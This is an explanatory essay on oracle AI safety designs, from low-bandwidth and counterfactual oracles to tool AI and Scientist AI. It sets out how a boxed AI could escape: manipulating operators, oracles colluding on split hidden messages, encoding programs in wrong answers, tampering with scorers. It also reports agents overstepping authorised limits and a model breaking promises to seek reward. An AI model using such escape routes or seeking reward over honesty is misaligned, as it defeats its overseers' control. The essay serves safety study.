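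Armstrong also argues that a safe oracle is strictly easier to make than a safe AI that acts on its own. Libertarians, communists and environmentalists would each want an autonomous AI to have different values, but they would all want a safe oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately. He says the difference between Hitler and Gandhi doesn't matter for a safe oracle. Describing a group's values takes a lot of information, so leaving them out should make the job many orders of magnitude easier, although he tells readers not to take the argument too literally.

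The argument shows that very different people could agree on how an oracle should behave, but not that they would be equally safe owners of one. Gandhi and Hitler might want the same kind of oracle, but Gandhi would certainly not want Hitler to have it. "Safe" here therefore means that the oracle does what it was designed to do, and doesn't cover any harm from misuse.

Later in the same paper, Armstrong is much less hopeful about the oracle's goals. He considers designing them so that they provably prevent harm to humanity, and says this problem is "not much simpler" for an oracle. Anyone who could solve it could most likely also build a safe autonomous AI. This is hard to reconcile with a reduction of many orders of magnitude. It may be easy to say that an oracle should answer accurately and stay in its box, but still very hard to build a superintelligence with exactly that goal.

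The weaker wording is therefore better for comparing oracles in general with other kinds of AI. Such a comparison has to include how people will respond to the system, who will control it and whether its goals are what its developers intended. "Strictly safer" is justified only for a narrower claim about removing an AI's physical powers while keeping everything else the same.

### Goal-directedness and human oversight

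Bostrom's comparison mixes two properties that Grace separates in *Superintelligence 15*. The first is *goal-directedness*, the extent to which a system acts on a set of preferences instead of following rules or reacting to whatever it receives. The second is *oversight*, the amount of continuing say people have in what the system does. A sovereign is highly goal-directed and is subject to little oversight. A genie can be just as goal-directed, but people tell it what to do next. Oracles are harder to place because an oracle might be an instrument with no preferences or a goal-directed system that can act only by answering.

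Oversight and goal-directedness can partly replace each other, because a machine needs to direct itself less when people direct it more. Grace also describes an exception, an AI that continually reads scientific papers and writes good popular science books. It runs without supervision but isn't trying to bring about any particular state of the world. She thinks such systems are plausible only for a limited range of tasks.

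Checking on a system once a day causes little delay, but if people have to understand every decision about how it uses its own computing power, the system could become extremely slow. Grace suspects that closely supervised systems might lose out to more autonomous ones even if supervision is well worth the delay, particularly when supervision's main purpose is to prevent unlikely disasters.

In 2026, some AI agents with internet access took actions that nobody had authorised. Current agents therefore don't reliably stay within the limits people set for them, and instructions alone are a poor substitute for oversight. These incidents don't show that the agents have hidden long-term goals, since an agent can also overstep by misreading its instructions or pursuing its task too narrowly. They also don't show how a superintelligence would behave. It might understand its limits better than current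 agents do, or it might break them without anyone noticing.

### Whether answering requires goals

Many people find oracles appealing because they seem to need no goals. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky says that people who reinvent the idea usually begin with this thought. He replies that an AI needs goals to decide how to think. It has to choose what to learn, which problem-solving methods to try and which answer to give. It may also have to improve its own code. Very few of the possible outputs are superintelligent answers, so something has to guide the AI towards one.

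He thinks people overlook this because answering feels effortless. If someone asks you the time and you say "7:30", you don't notice that you wanted to answer, knew to look at your watch, and turned your head using a skill you began to learn as an infant. You also relied on a watch that other people had designed carefully. Because all this goes unnoticed, answering a question seems like something a mind could do without wanting anything.

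Yudkowsky's imagined opponent then suggests a goal that forbids the AI to affect the world except through its answers, with an infinite penalty for breaking the rule. But the AI can't avoid having other effects, because computers are physical objects. The gravity of a spinning hard drive slightly moves nearby things, and in a chaotic world such small disturbances can eventually have large effects.

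The infinite penalty then makes the goal useless. If an action *a* has a probability *p*(*a*) of some forbidden effect, and *v*(*a*) is its ordinary value when there is no such effect, its expected value is

$$p(a)\times(-\infty)+(1-p(a))\times v(a)=-\infty\quad\text{whenever }p(a)>0$$

Every action, including doing nothing, has the same value, so the goal gives the AI no reason to choose one over another. A finite penalty would avoid this, but the developers would then have to say which effects count and how much. Yudkowsky says this is a big problem that would require much of the same work as building an AI with good goals, though he doesn't claim it is impossible.

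He also doubts that a fully trustworthy oracle would leave much for people to do. To answer the question "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?", it would need to know what the right thing is. If it knew that, it would also know which questions people ought to ask, so people could just let it act. This is a good objection to asking an oracle to settle everything, but a weaker one to asking it to prove a theorem, which doesn't require it to know anything about right and wrong.

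Yudkowsky shows that good answers require a powerful search, but a system can search powerfully without having goals about the world. A chess program searches millions of positions and is superhuman at choosing moves, but it doesn't try to keep its opponent away from the tournament, because it searches only moves on the board. The important question is whether a system could answer any question equally well with its search limited in a similar way. A general system would have to model people and computers, including itself, so it could at least find plans that involve them. Yudkowsky expects anything that powerful to be dangerous, whatever one calls its goals.

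In a comment below the essay, he wrote that Bostrom's interest in oracles led him to reconsider the idea every year or so and ask how much safety it would add. He thought the proper name was "Friendly Oracle AI", because its builders would still have to do all the theoretical work.

### Tools and services

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for goal-free systems in a critique of the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. He complained that it had published almost nothing on whether people could build a general AI as a tool instead of an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. A *tool AI* would do the same for much harder problems, and people would decide whether to follow its suggestions.

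Yudkowsky replied that tool AI hadn't been the obvious solution to John McCarthy, I. J. Good or Marvin Minsky, three pioneers of the field. That is a fair defence against the charge of ignoring something obvious, but it leaves open whether tool AI would be safe. The comparison with maps has a more serious weakness. A driver can easily judge a route by its length, likely travel time and perhaps its toll. A plan to cure cancer might run to thousands of pages and have side effects that nobody thought to ask about. The tool would have to decide which side effects to mention, so its users would face the same problem as with a genie's preview.

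One reader of Grace's notes still couldn't see why advanced AI should be so different from existing software, which seems docile and mostly causes trouble by failing to do anything useful. Bostrom's answer is that ordinary software very often fails to do what its programmers intended, but isn't capable enough to cause a global catastrophe. Since its safety depends on this limited capability rather than on reliability, it is a poor model for a superintelligence.

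Bostrom also doubts that special-purpose programs could replace general intelligence, because the economy contains too many tasks and they would keep changing while people wrote the programs. A system that could learn new tasks for itself would be far more useful, but it would have to reason and plan across many subjects. According to the summary in *From Superinelligence*, the powerful internal search that such a tool needs might accidentally produce agent-like behaviour that its developers had taken no precautions against. In a passage quoted from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom even suggests that an explicitly agent-like design could make a superintelligence more predictable, because its developers would know where to look for its goals.

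Drexler argues that general ability does not have to belong to a single system. He describes a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each perform a task and some of them develop new systems. A company designing a bridge might use one service to propose shapes, another to calculate loads and a third to look for faults. Together, such services could do almost anything a general agent could, and people could check or replace each one. Drexler gives language translation as an example of a service that could become superintelligent and still be safe.

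Drexler and Yudkowsky also disagree about optimisation, which means searching hard for whatever scores best by some measure. Yudkowsky thinks a powerful optimisation process that doesn't share human values is frightening in itself. Drexler argues that strong optimisation for a bounded task can constrain what a system does. If engineers push a translation system hard to be fast, cheap and accurate, it has little room to spend effort on anything else. This argument seems more convincing for translation than for a task such as winning a war, where doing the job well includes influencing people.

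Drexler applies the same idea to advice. He accepts that a system optimised for good results has reason to manipulate its clients, and argues that good advice doesn't require this kind of optimisation. A simple formula shows the difference. Suppose an adviser chooses a message *m*, the client then takes an action *a* with probability *P*(*a* | *m*), and the action has an expected value *V*(*a*). An adviser optimised for results picks the message that maximises

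$$\sum_a P(a\mid m)\,V(a)$$

The message affects this sum only by changing what the client does, so the adviser chooses its words entirely for their influence. For example, suppose surgery has a 70% chance of curing a patient and exercise has a 60% chance. After an honest explanation, the patient is equally likely to choose either, and the chance of a cure is 65%. If a frightening exaggeration makes the patient choose surgery 90% of the time, the chance rises to 69%. The adviser therefore has a reason to exaggerate even though it aims to cure people.

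Drexler would have an oracle estimate the costs, benefits and risks of each option on its own, without trying to affect the choice. It would report 70% and 60% and leave the decision to the patient. He warns that competition could still favour systems with appealing messages, since clients may prefer an adviser who sounds sure.

He also acknowledges that AI services could empower bad actors, as Bostrom's oracle could, and could help someone build a dangerous general agent. He says his approach mitigates the problem of controlling such agents but doesn't solve it, and that people need to study how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging among the services. His proposal is most useful to developers who haven't built a general superintelligence. Those who already have one could divide a task into small pieces and give each piece to a separate copy, but every copy would still be a general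 system whose goals they don't know.

### Scientist AI

In 2025, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", designed to have no goals and to explain the world without acting in it. One part would propose theories to account for the available data. Another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflected its uncertainty. Training would reward good explanations and calibrated probabilities, rather than answers that people liked or effects on the world.

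On Grace's axes, Scientist AI has very little goal-directedness, as Karnofsky wanted for his tools. Yudkowsky's objection still partly applies, because a system with limited computing time has to choose which theories to explore and may find that some ways of choosing work much better than others. The proposal depends on limiting those choices to the current explanation, without the system also learning to influence which data or questions it gets next. It is not yet known whether training can guarantee this in a superintelligent system.

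People could also supply the missing goals. Someone could ask which action was most likely to make them rich, carry it out, report what happened and ask again. A simple program could repeat this loop without a human, and the combined system would be an agent even though the part that answered the questions had no goals. Scientist AI therefore gives no protection against misuse unless its operators also control what people ask and what they connect to it.

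Bengio and his colleagues suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail for AI agents. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action would cause serious harm, and the agent could act only if the estimate was low enough. This would automate some of the oversight that Grace assigns to people, which could remove much of the delay. But the limit for each action would have to be very strict. If an agent took 10,000 actions, each with an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%. The estimates would also have to be right about rare events, including actions that look harmless separately but are dangerous together.

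## Limiting how much an answer can say

Drexler's services and Bengio's Scientist AI are attempts to build systems without dangerous goals. A developer who already has a superintelligent AI, and can't tell what its goals are, can instead limit how much it says. This limit reduces the AI's options without changing its goals, so it can help even if those goals are terrible.

### Counting the possible answers

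An answer's *bandwidth* is the amount of information it can convey, measured in *bits*. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, and a choice among *N* options carries at most log₂ *N* bits. An AI that may say "yes", "no" or "undetermined" can convey up to about 1.58 bits per answer. If it may give a probability to the nearest tenth of a percent, it has 1,001 possible answers, so each one can convey just under 10 bits.

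Bandwidth depends on the number of options the AI can choose from and has little to do with the length of the text. If the operators write two 500-page reports and let the AI pick one, its choice conveys one bit. If the AI writes its own twenty-word message from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, it can choose among 10⁸⁰ sequences, or about 266 bits. Most of those sequences are nonsense, but the sensible ones still far outnumber what people could read in advance.

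Each additional yes-or-no answer doubles the number of possible *transcripts*, or full records of the AI's answers. One answer allows two transcripts, two answers allow four, and *n* answers allow 2ⁿ. Twenty answers allow 1,048,576, which is why a good player of Twenty Questions can pick out one object from about a million. The count is the same if the questioner bases each question on the previous reply, because each reply can at most double the number of possible transcripts.

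A hostile AI would choose whichever transcript was worst for its operators, so a tiny chance of disaster per transcript offers little reassurance. Suppose, for illustration, that each possible transcript has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being disastrous. A single yes-or-no answer allows two transcripts, and the chance that at least one is disastrous is about two in a million. Twenty answers allow about a million transcripts, which raises the chance to about 65%. Real transcripts don't carry equal, independent risks, and a long series of answers about multiplication may contain nothing dangerous.

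### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, turn the idea into a design. They assume that containment works perfectly but make pessimistic assumptions about nearly everything else. They assume that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent, that it aims to escape, and that at least one possible output would eventually lead people to release it. They don't need to know what this output is. It might be a bribe, a threat, a show of kindness, or an answer that subtly changes the world in a way that leads to the AI's release.

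In their model, the AI tries to make a score, called its *reward*, as high as possible. People ask a question, and the AI chooses one output from a set {*o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₙ, *e*}. Most of these outputs end the episode, but *e* frees the AI and gives it the highest possible reward. Any sufficiently intelligent AI will therefore choose *e*.

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst because nobody knows how powerful such systems could become or how easily they could manipulate people, and because a design that is safe against an arbitrarily intelligent AI should also be safe against a weaker one.

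Their *low-bandwidth oracle* has to choose its answer from a list *L* that its operators drew up beforehand and checked to make sure that nothing on it could lead to the AI's release. The AI would still prefer *e*, but *e* isn't on the list. The most extreme list contains only "yes" and "no".

If the list is short, people can read every entry. For questions that need more general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating *K*, the length of the shortest message that could be dangerous, and permitting only shorter messages. They give no method for estimating *K*, and it is hard to see how anyone could do it with confidence. Finding a dangerous message of 200 bits would show that *K* is at most 200, but failing to find a shorter one would show very little, because a superintelligent AI might still find one. *K* also depends on the question, and may be as low as one bit for "Should we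 let you out?"

The list supplies only part of the question. The operators also need a rule for rewarding the answer, and in one of the paper's examples the AI picks the company whose shares will do best over the next week. If *r* is the company's eventual rank among the |*L*| companies on the list, the AI's reward is

$$R=\frac{|L|-r}{|L|-1}$$

With 100 companies, the AI earns 1 for naming the best performer and 0 for naming the worst, though publishing a prediction could affect the share price and so help bring about the predicted result. The operators may not have to state their rule, because a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out what they wanted. They could therefore use it for goals that they would recognise only when they saw them.

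Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), a post offering $1,000 for good questions to put to oracles, gives a more ambitious example. A funder wants to know which of a million AI safety projects to support. The AI names team A, the funder picks team B at random, and both teams get money for a year. The AI earns its reward if the funder then judges that team A did better.

An answer can convey few bits and still be chosen from a list too long for anyone to check. Naming one project in a million conveys almost 20 bits, about as much as twenty yes-or-no answers. The operators are supposed to check beforehand that every option is safe. At one minute per project, that would take one person more than eight years of full-time work, and a minute isn't long enough to spot a project that would speed up a dangerous technology.

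### Rewarding one answer at a time

A list of safe answers may stop being safe when the AI gives several in a row, because answers that are harmless individually could together spell out a message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want the reward to be *episodic*, meaning that the AI pursues only the reward for its next answer and not some state of the world after many questions. The operators ask one question, wait until they can judge the answer, give the reward and end the episode before asking anything else.

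For example, suppose a good answer earns 1 point, a bad answer earns none, and release earns 100. Suppose also that a certain pattern of twenty answers, most of them wrong, would lead the operators to release the AI. An AI that cares about its total can earn 20 points by answering well or about 100 by producing the pattern, so it produces the pattern. An AI that cares only about the current answer has reason to answer well each time, because release would come too late to count.

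This safeguard is slow. A question about which team to fund takes a year to settle, and nobody may ask the oracle anything else in the meantime.

It also depends on the AI wanting its rewards and ignoring what happens later. Operators of an untrusted AI can decide when to hand out rewards, but they can't be sure that either condition holds. An AI with a long-range goal of its own might accept low scores for years if doing so helped it escape. The paper avoids this problem by modelling the AI as a maximiser of the reward its designers chose. If the AI has other goals, the list still restricts what it can say, but episodic reward gives it no reason to behave. Even if the operators wipe its memory after each answer, the wording of a new question might reveal what it said before.

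Using a new oracle for each question doesn't remove the difficulty. In the paper's example, the operators trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. Since 32 × 32 = 1,024, they might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits of the answer and another for the last 5.

Each oracle would still choose from a safe list, but the two answers together make a 10-bit message, and nobody has checked whether the 1,024 possible combinations are safe. If the operators can't reward the first oracle until the second has answered, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. Both oracles collect the larger reward once someone reads the whole message and releases them. They may not need to communicate if each can predict which message the other will choose.

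The danger is much smaller if the operators can check the first half of an answer before asking for the second. For example, a water company might be searching for a leak in a city with 32 districts of 32 streets each. The first oracle names a district. Engineers close that district's valve and see whether the loss of water stops. If it does, they reward the first oracle, switch it off and ask a second oracle for the street. Only one district is right, so the first oracle can't use its answer to send a hidden message without giving up its reward.

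People can't test half of the combination to a lock with 1,024 settings, because the lock stays shut until both halves are right. Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that the best questions for a low-bandwidth oracle are those people can break into small parts and verify one by one.

### Can yes-or-no questions spell out anything?

Many people object that a yes-or-no rule is no restriction, because a user can still extract a whole program one bit at a time. A byte contains 8 bits, so a program of 2,000 bytes, about as long as a page of text, takes 16,000 questions. The AI would be choosing from 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible programs, and that number has 4,817 digits.

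A person asking one question every ten seconds would have the whole program after about 44 hours, and a script could get it much faster. The objection is therefore right that limiting the length of each answer doesn't limit how much the AI can convey in total.

A limit on the number of questions does prevent this. Someone with only twenty yes-or-no questions would get the first two and a half bytes of the program, which is useless. The operators would also need to count questions across all users and all copies of the AI. If a company gave each of its 800 employees twenty questions, the employees could pool their answers to assemble the same 2,000-byte program without any of them exceeding the limit.

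The risk also depends on what people do with the combined answers. A printed list of 16,000 yes-or-no answers does nothing by itself, but it becomes a program when someone puts the answers in order and runs them on a computer. A user who asks for the code digit by digit is choosing to do this.

An AI would have a harder time smuggling out a program without a willing user. It could encode the program in its wrong answers to unrelated questions, but people who didn't suspect a hidden message would just think the AI was unreliable. A reader, such as another AI that studied the records later, would have to look for the message. Operators could make its discovery less likely by deleting answers they no longer needed.

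These counts cover only the answers that people mean to read, but an AI might also convey information in unintended ways, such as by how long it takes to respond. In a comment on *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, John Maxwell likened Barstad's proposal to a low-bandwidth oracle. He thought of such limits as probabilistic safety measures, because whoever or whatever checks the output could miss something. Such measures can be worth having if developers combine many of them in the right way.

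### When one bit is harmful

Suppose that the operators ask one question, the AI replies with a single bit, and no information leaks out in any other way. The answer can still do harm if people act on it. But the AI can only choose between the two courses of action that the operators had prepared, one for "yes" and one for "no". If *H*(yes) and *H*(no) are the harms that would follow from those courses, then

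$$\text{harm}\leq\max\{H(\text{yes}),H(\text{no})\}$$

The worst that a one-bit answer can do is therefore to select the worse of the two plans.

Suppose a doctor asks an AI whether to treat a patient with surgery or a drug. Both treatments are reasonable, but 8% of such patients die after surgery and 5% after taking the drug. A hostile AI could recommend surgery and raise the patient's risk of death by three percentage points. This is a serious harm, but the doctor might have made the same choice without the AI. If hospitals followed the same bad advice for 10,000 patients, about 300 more people would die than if all had taken the drug. The bound applies to each answer separately, so the total harm can grow with the number of questions.

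The bound gives almost no protection to a government that asks whether to launch a military strike, because one of the two answers could lead to nuclear war. The government would do better to ask which of two acceptable ceasefire offers to send first. A hostile AI could still choose the worse offer, but it couldn't choose the strike.

A wrong answer about multiplication can be dangerous, though it usually does little harm. Suppose a nurse has to give a 70-kilogram patient 0.4 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight. The nurse asks the AI whether 0.4 × 70 is 280, and it answers yes. The right dose is 28 milligrams, so if nobody checks the answer, the patient gets ten times that amount.

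The bound depends on how harmful the two courses really are, which may differ from what the operators believe. Suppose they ask which of two reputable database programs to install on the computers that guard the AI, thinking the choice hardly matters. If the AI has found a flaw in one program that would let it escape, it needs only a one-bit answer to recommend that program.

A commenter on *Contest* describes a similar problem on a larger scale. Suppose a hostile AI is about to arise and one of the plans on the oracle's list would stop it. If the hostile AI would give the oracle its maximum reward after taking over, the oracle has reason to recommend a different plan. The operators may see two sensible research programmes and not know that only one of them prevents a catastrophe. Rewarding the oracle one answer at a time doesn't help if the takeover happens before the episode ends.

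People may also fail to follow the plans they prepared. If an AI unexpectedly answers that a city's main bridge is unsafe, the mayor might close every bridge in the city or ask the AI to explain itself at length. The operators can rely on the bound only if they decide beforehand what they will do after each answer and then do it.

If the two courses of action would turn out equally well, the AI's advice is worthless but can do no harm. A larger difference between them makes the advice more valuable and also gives the AI more influence. The most suitable questions are therefore those where both courses are acceptable but one is much better, such as which of two promising cancer drugs to test first. A hostile AI could delay the better drug, but the researchers would also have risked that delay by tossing a coin.

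### How much more free text allows

An AI that is allowed to write anything can suggest a course of action its operators didn't prepare, and argue for it. We now have good evidence about how well existing AI systems argue. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters who had competed at world championships, and professional canvassers.

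In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British public policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The debaters chose their issues, did research in advance, practised on real participants and competed for bonuses of £1,000.

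The AI systems shifted attitudes by about 14 points more than the control conversations did. The debaters shifted them by about 6 points less than the AI, as did the canvassers, who had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. In the first two experiments, no person's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap. They gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Separately, they made the AI write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them.

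| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay in seconds | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Less than 1 | 0 |

The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters. The researchers think much of the unrestricted AI's advantage came from the amount of information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted AI. Across the groups, the number of these claims predicted persuasion very well. The researchers can't say why. A long list of claims might contain the one that convinces a particular reader, or it might just make the case look strong.

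False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants were also bad at noticing them. Their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. This suggests that operators who read an AI's advice can't rely on sensing when something is wrong.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

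When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. They also found no lasting effect on donations. The fading matters less for an AI in a box, which might need to convince someone only once.

These experiments don't show that an AI could persuade its operators to release it. The participants were volunteers in online studies, discussing policies or giving away a small sum, and they weren't instructed to resist. An oracle's operators would know that the AI was untrusted and could agree on strict rules beforehand. The AI models were also following instructions to persuade, so their success isn't evidence that they had hidden goals. But the models were much less capable than a superintelligence would be, so operators can't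 use the results to determine how little text would be safe.

The restricted AI is the study's closest test of low bandwidth, but it could still write anything within its word limit. It wrote roughly 350 words per conversation, compared with about 1,900 for the unrestricted AI. This reduction of about four fifths removed less than a third of the persuasive effect. A word limit would probably have to be far stricter than 50 words per message to approach the safety of a short list of answers that people had read in advance.

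## Rewarding answers so that manipulation gains nothing

Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design, the *counterfactual oracle*, restricts when the oracle can be rewarded instead of which answers it can give. The oracle may write any answer, but it can earn a reward only when nobody reads the answer.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose a newspaper's AI publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run. If the figure is high, readers withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a formula for such a case. If the AI announces a probability *p*, the true probability becomes

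$$f(p)=p-\tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each become correct if announced. An AI rewarded only for accuracy could announce any of the three, and its choice might decide whether the bank survives.

An AI that wanted the best possible score would do something worse and start a bank run, even with no wish to harm the bank. Suppose it announces a probability *p* of a run, then loses (1 − *p*)² points if there is a run and *p*² points if there isn't. If it announces 10% or 90%, it loses 0.09 points on average. If it announces that a run is certain, the true probability rises to 94.6% and it loses only 0.054 points on average, less than with any other forecast.

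The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) calls forecasts *performative* if they can change what they predict. Some performative forecasts make themselves false. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads a government to impose social distancing, which prevents the predicted rise.

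Even a simple forecaster can have such an effect. In an experiment described in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), people repeatedly chose whether to take one box or two while an AI predicted their choice. Although the AI followed a fixed policy, learned nothing about the participants and wasn't trying to influence them, its accuracy rose modestly, from 50.7% to 59.2%, because they changed their behaviour.

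### How the counterfactual oracle works

Suppose the operators want to know how much a company will earn next month. The oracle writes a forecast, *o*. A random device outside the oracle's control then determines whether an *erasure event*, *E*, occurs. If it does, nobody sees the forecast. An automatic system waits until the company reports its actual earnings, *F*, and rewards the oracle according to how close the forecast was. If *E* doesn't occur, people read the forecast and the oracle gets a reward of zero.

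*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) presents the same procedure as a coin toss between a "read mode", in which the reward is always zero, and a "reward mode", in which nobody reads the answer. Scoring has to be automatic because a human scorer would have to read the answer.

The reward is

$$R=I_E\cdot S(F,o)$$

where *I*<sub>E</sub> is 1 if the erasure event occurs and 0 otherwise, and *S* is a scoring rule. The rule should be *proper*, which means that a forecaster can't expect to do better than by reporting what it really believes. For example, suppose a forecaster thinks that the chance of rain is 70%. If it loses the square of its error, reporting 70% costs 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 on average, while reporting 100% costs 0.30. If it loses the plain size of its error instead, reporting 70% costs 0.42 and reporting 100% still costs 0.30,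 so it would do better to exaggerate. The squared rule is proper and the plain one isn't.

For a quantity such as earnings, the operators can use *S*(*F*, *o*) = −(*F* − *o*)². The oracle's expected reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=P(E)\,\mathbb{E}[S(F,o)\mid E]+(1-P(E))\times 0=-P(E)\left[\mathrm{Var}(F\mid E)+\big(\mathbb{E}(F\mid E)-o\big)^2\right]$$

The oracle can't change *P*(*E*), because the random device is out of its reach. It can't change the variance either, because nobody sees the forecast when *E* occurs. It controls only the last term, which is smallest when

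$$o=\mathbb{E}(F\mid E)$$

The AI's best answer is therefore the earnings it expects if nobody reads the forecast. A message written to persuade the operators to release the AI gets no reward, because it can persuade them only if they read it, and the reward is then zero.

Erasures can be rare, because *P*(*E*) multiplies the whole expected reward without changing which forecast is best. The operators could hide one forecast in a hundred and use the other ninety-nine. But the oracle must not be able to predict which forecasts they will hide. If it could, it might forecast honestly on those occasions and write anything on the others.

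*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the design as a diagram of two worlds, the actual one and one in which nobody reads the answer. Only the second affects the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the first. In a variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the model the AI uses for planning, so the operators never have to discard an answer. The 2021 paper also notes that people who ask about future risks want the forecasts to turn out false, because they hope to act on the warning. A counterfactual oracle suits this purpose because it would report how far an epidemic would spread if nobody received the warning.

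### A company that would earn 6

Armstrong and O'Rorke tried the idea on a small neural network that forecast the earnings of 26 fictional companies. During training, the network's error fell to zero on the forecasts nobody read, but not on those that people read.

For example, suppose a company would earn 6 if nobody read a forecast of its earnings, and 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × *o* if investors read a forecast of *o*. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6. When investors read that forecast, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, which is 1.8 more than forecast.

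If the operators tried to correct this by having the oracle announce 7.8 next time, the company would earn 8.88. Announcing 8.88 would lead to about 9.53, and the figures would keep climbing towards 10.5, where the forecast comes true because 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. An oracle rewarded for accuracy on forecasts people had read would learn to announce 10.5. The counterfactual oracle isn't rewarded on those forecasts, so its remaining error on them is what the design should produce. The network couldn't have manipulated anyone, so the experiment confirms the arithmetic but provides little evidence about a superintelligence.

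Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such a forecast describes a world where nobody has read it, which is the wrong world once investors have read the number 6. A smaller mismatch is that *E*(*F* | *E*) is the value expected when a forecast was due but failed to appear. If investors had come to rely on the oracle, its silence might itself upset the market.

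The objection matters less if people only need to know which option is best. If investors read the counterfactual forecasts for all 26 companies and respond to each one in the same way, every company earns 1.3 times its forecast, so the top company stays on top. A question is *top-answer-preserving* if the best answer when nobody reads it is still the best after people do. "Which of these companies will earn most?" qualifies here, but "Which of the two roads to the coast will have less traffic on Saturday?" doesn't, because drivers who read the answer will fill the road it names.

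### Tampering, second oracles and unscorable questions

The derivation assumes that the oracle can't tamper with the automatic scorer. The scorer has to process every hidden forecast, so a forecast that exploited a bug in the scorer's software might earn the maximum score without being accurate.

The operators also have to prevent anyone from changing the zero reward for forecasts that people read. Suppose erasures have a probability of 1% and an accurate hidden forecast earns 1 point, so an honest oracle has an expected reward of 0.01 points. A manipulative message earns nothing if the machine hides it. But if there is a 2% chance that people who read it will change the oracle's recorded reward to 1, its expected reward is 0.99 × 0.02, or about 0.02 points, which is about twice the reward for honesty. Rarer erasures make the oracle more useful, but they also make it more sensitive to small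 security weaknesses. The operators should at least make the reward final and end the episode before anyone reads the forecast.

Erasure can fail if there is a second oracle. Suppose two copies of the oracle forecast the earnings of the company that would earn 6, and each has its own random device. When the machine hides the first copy's forecast, people will usually still read the second's. The first copy then scores best by predicting 4.2 + 0.6 times the second copy's forecast, and the second is in the same position. If each expects the other to reason the same way, both will announce about 10.5, which is again a self-fulfilling forecast. The operators can prevent this by using one random device to hide all the forecasts together. They also must not ask the question again after an erasure.

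The design also limits what people can ask, because a machine must be able to measure the outcome later, in a world where nobody has seen the answer. The company's earnings qualify because it will publish them anyway, but a cure for cancer does not, because nobody can test a cure they haven't seen. The operators could instead ask which of ten drugs already in trials will work best, since those trials will go ahead regardless. Questions about the distant future also take a long time to score, so a forecast of the sea level in 2070 earns no reward until then.

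### Whether a trained system pursues its reward

Even if all these precautions work, the derivation covers only an oracle that chooses whatever maximises *R*. Training favours systems whose behaviour has earned reward, but this doesn't necessarily give them the goal of earning it.

For example, suppose the developers train an oracle on old company accounts, whose figures no forecast can affect. The training could produce an oracle that tries to score well on forecasts that nobody reads, or one that tries to make all its forecasts come true. Both would give the same answers throughout training, so the developers couldn't tell them apart by their rewards. Once investors begin to read the forecasts, the second oracle has a reason to push the forecasts it announces towards 10.5.

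The best recent evidence that training can produce reward-seeking comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained copies of the same language model, each on one of two sets of invented documents. In one set, an automatic grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

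A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if they had described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Further training had made the model much more responsive to what it believed would earn reward. In a separate test, another model also became far more responsive after it was trained to cheat, with its average shift towards the grader's preference rising from 33 to 86 percentage points.

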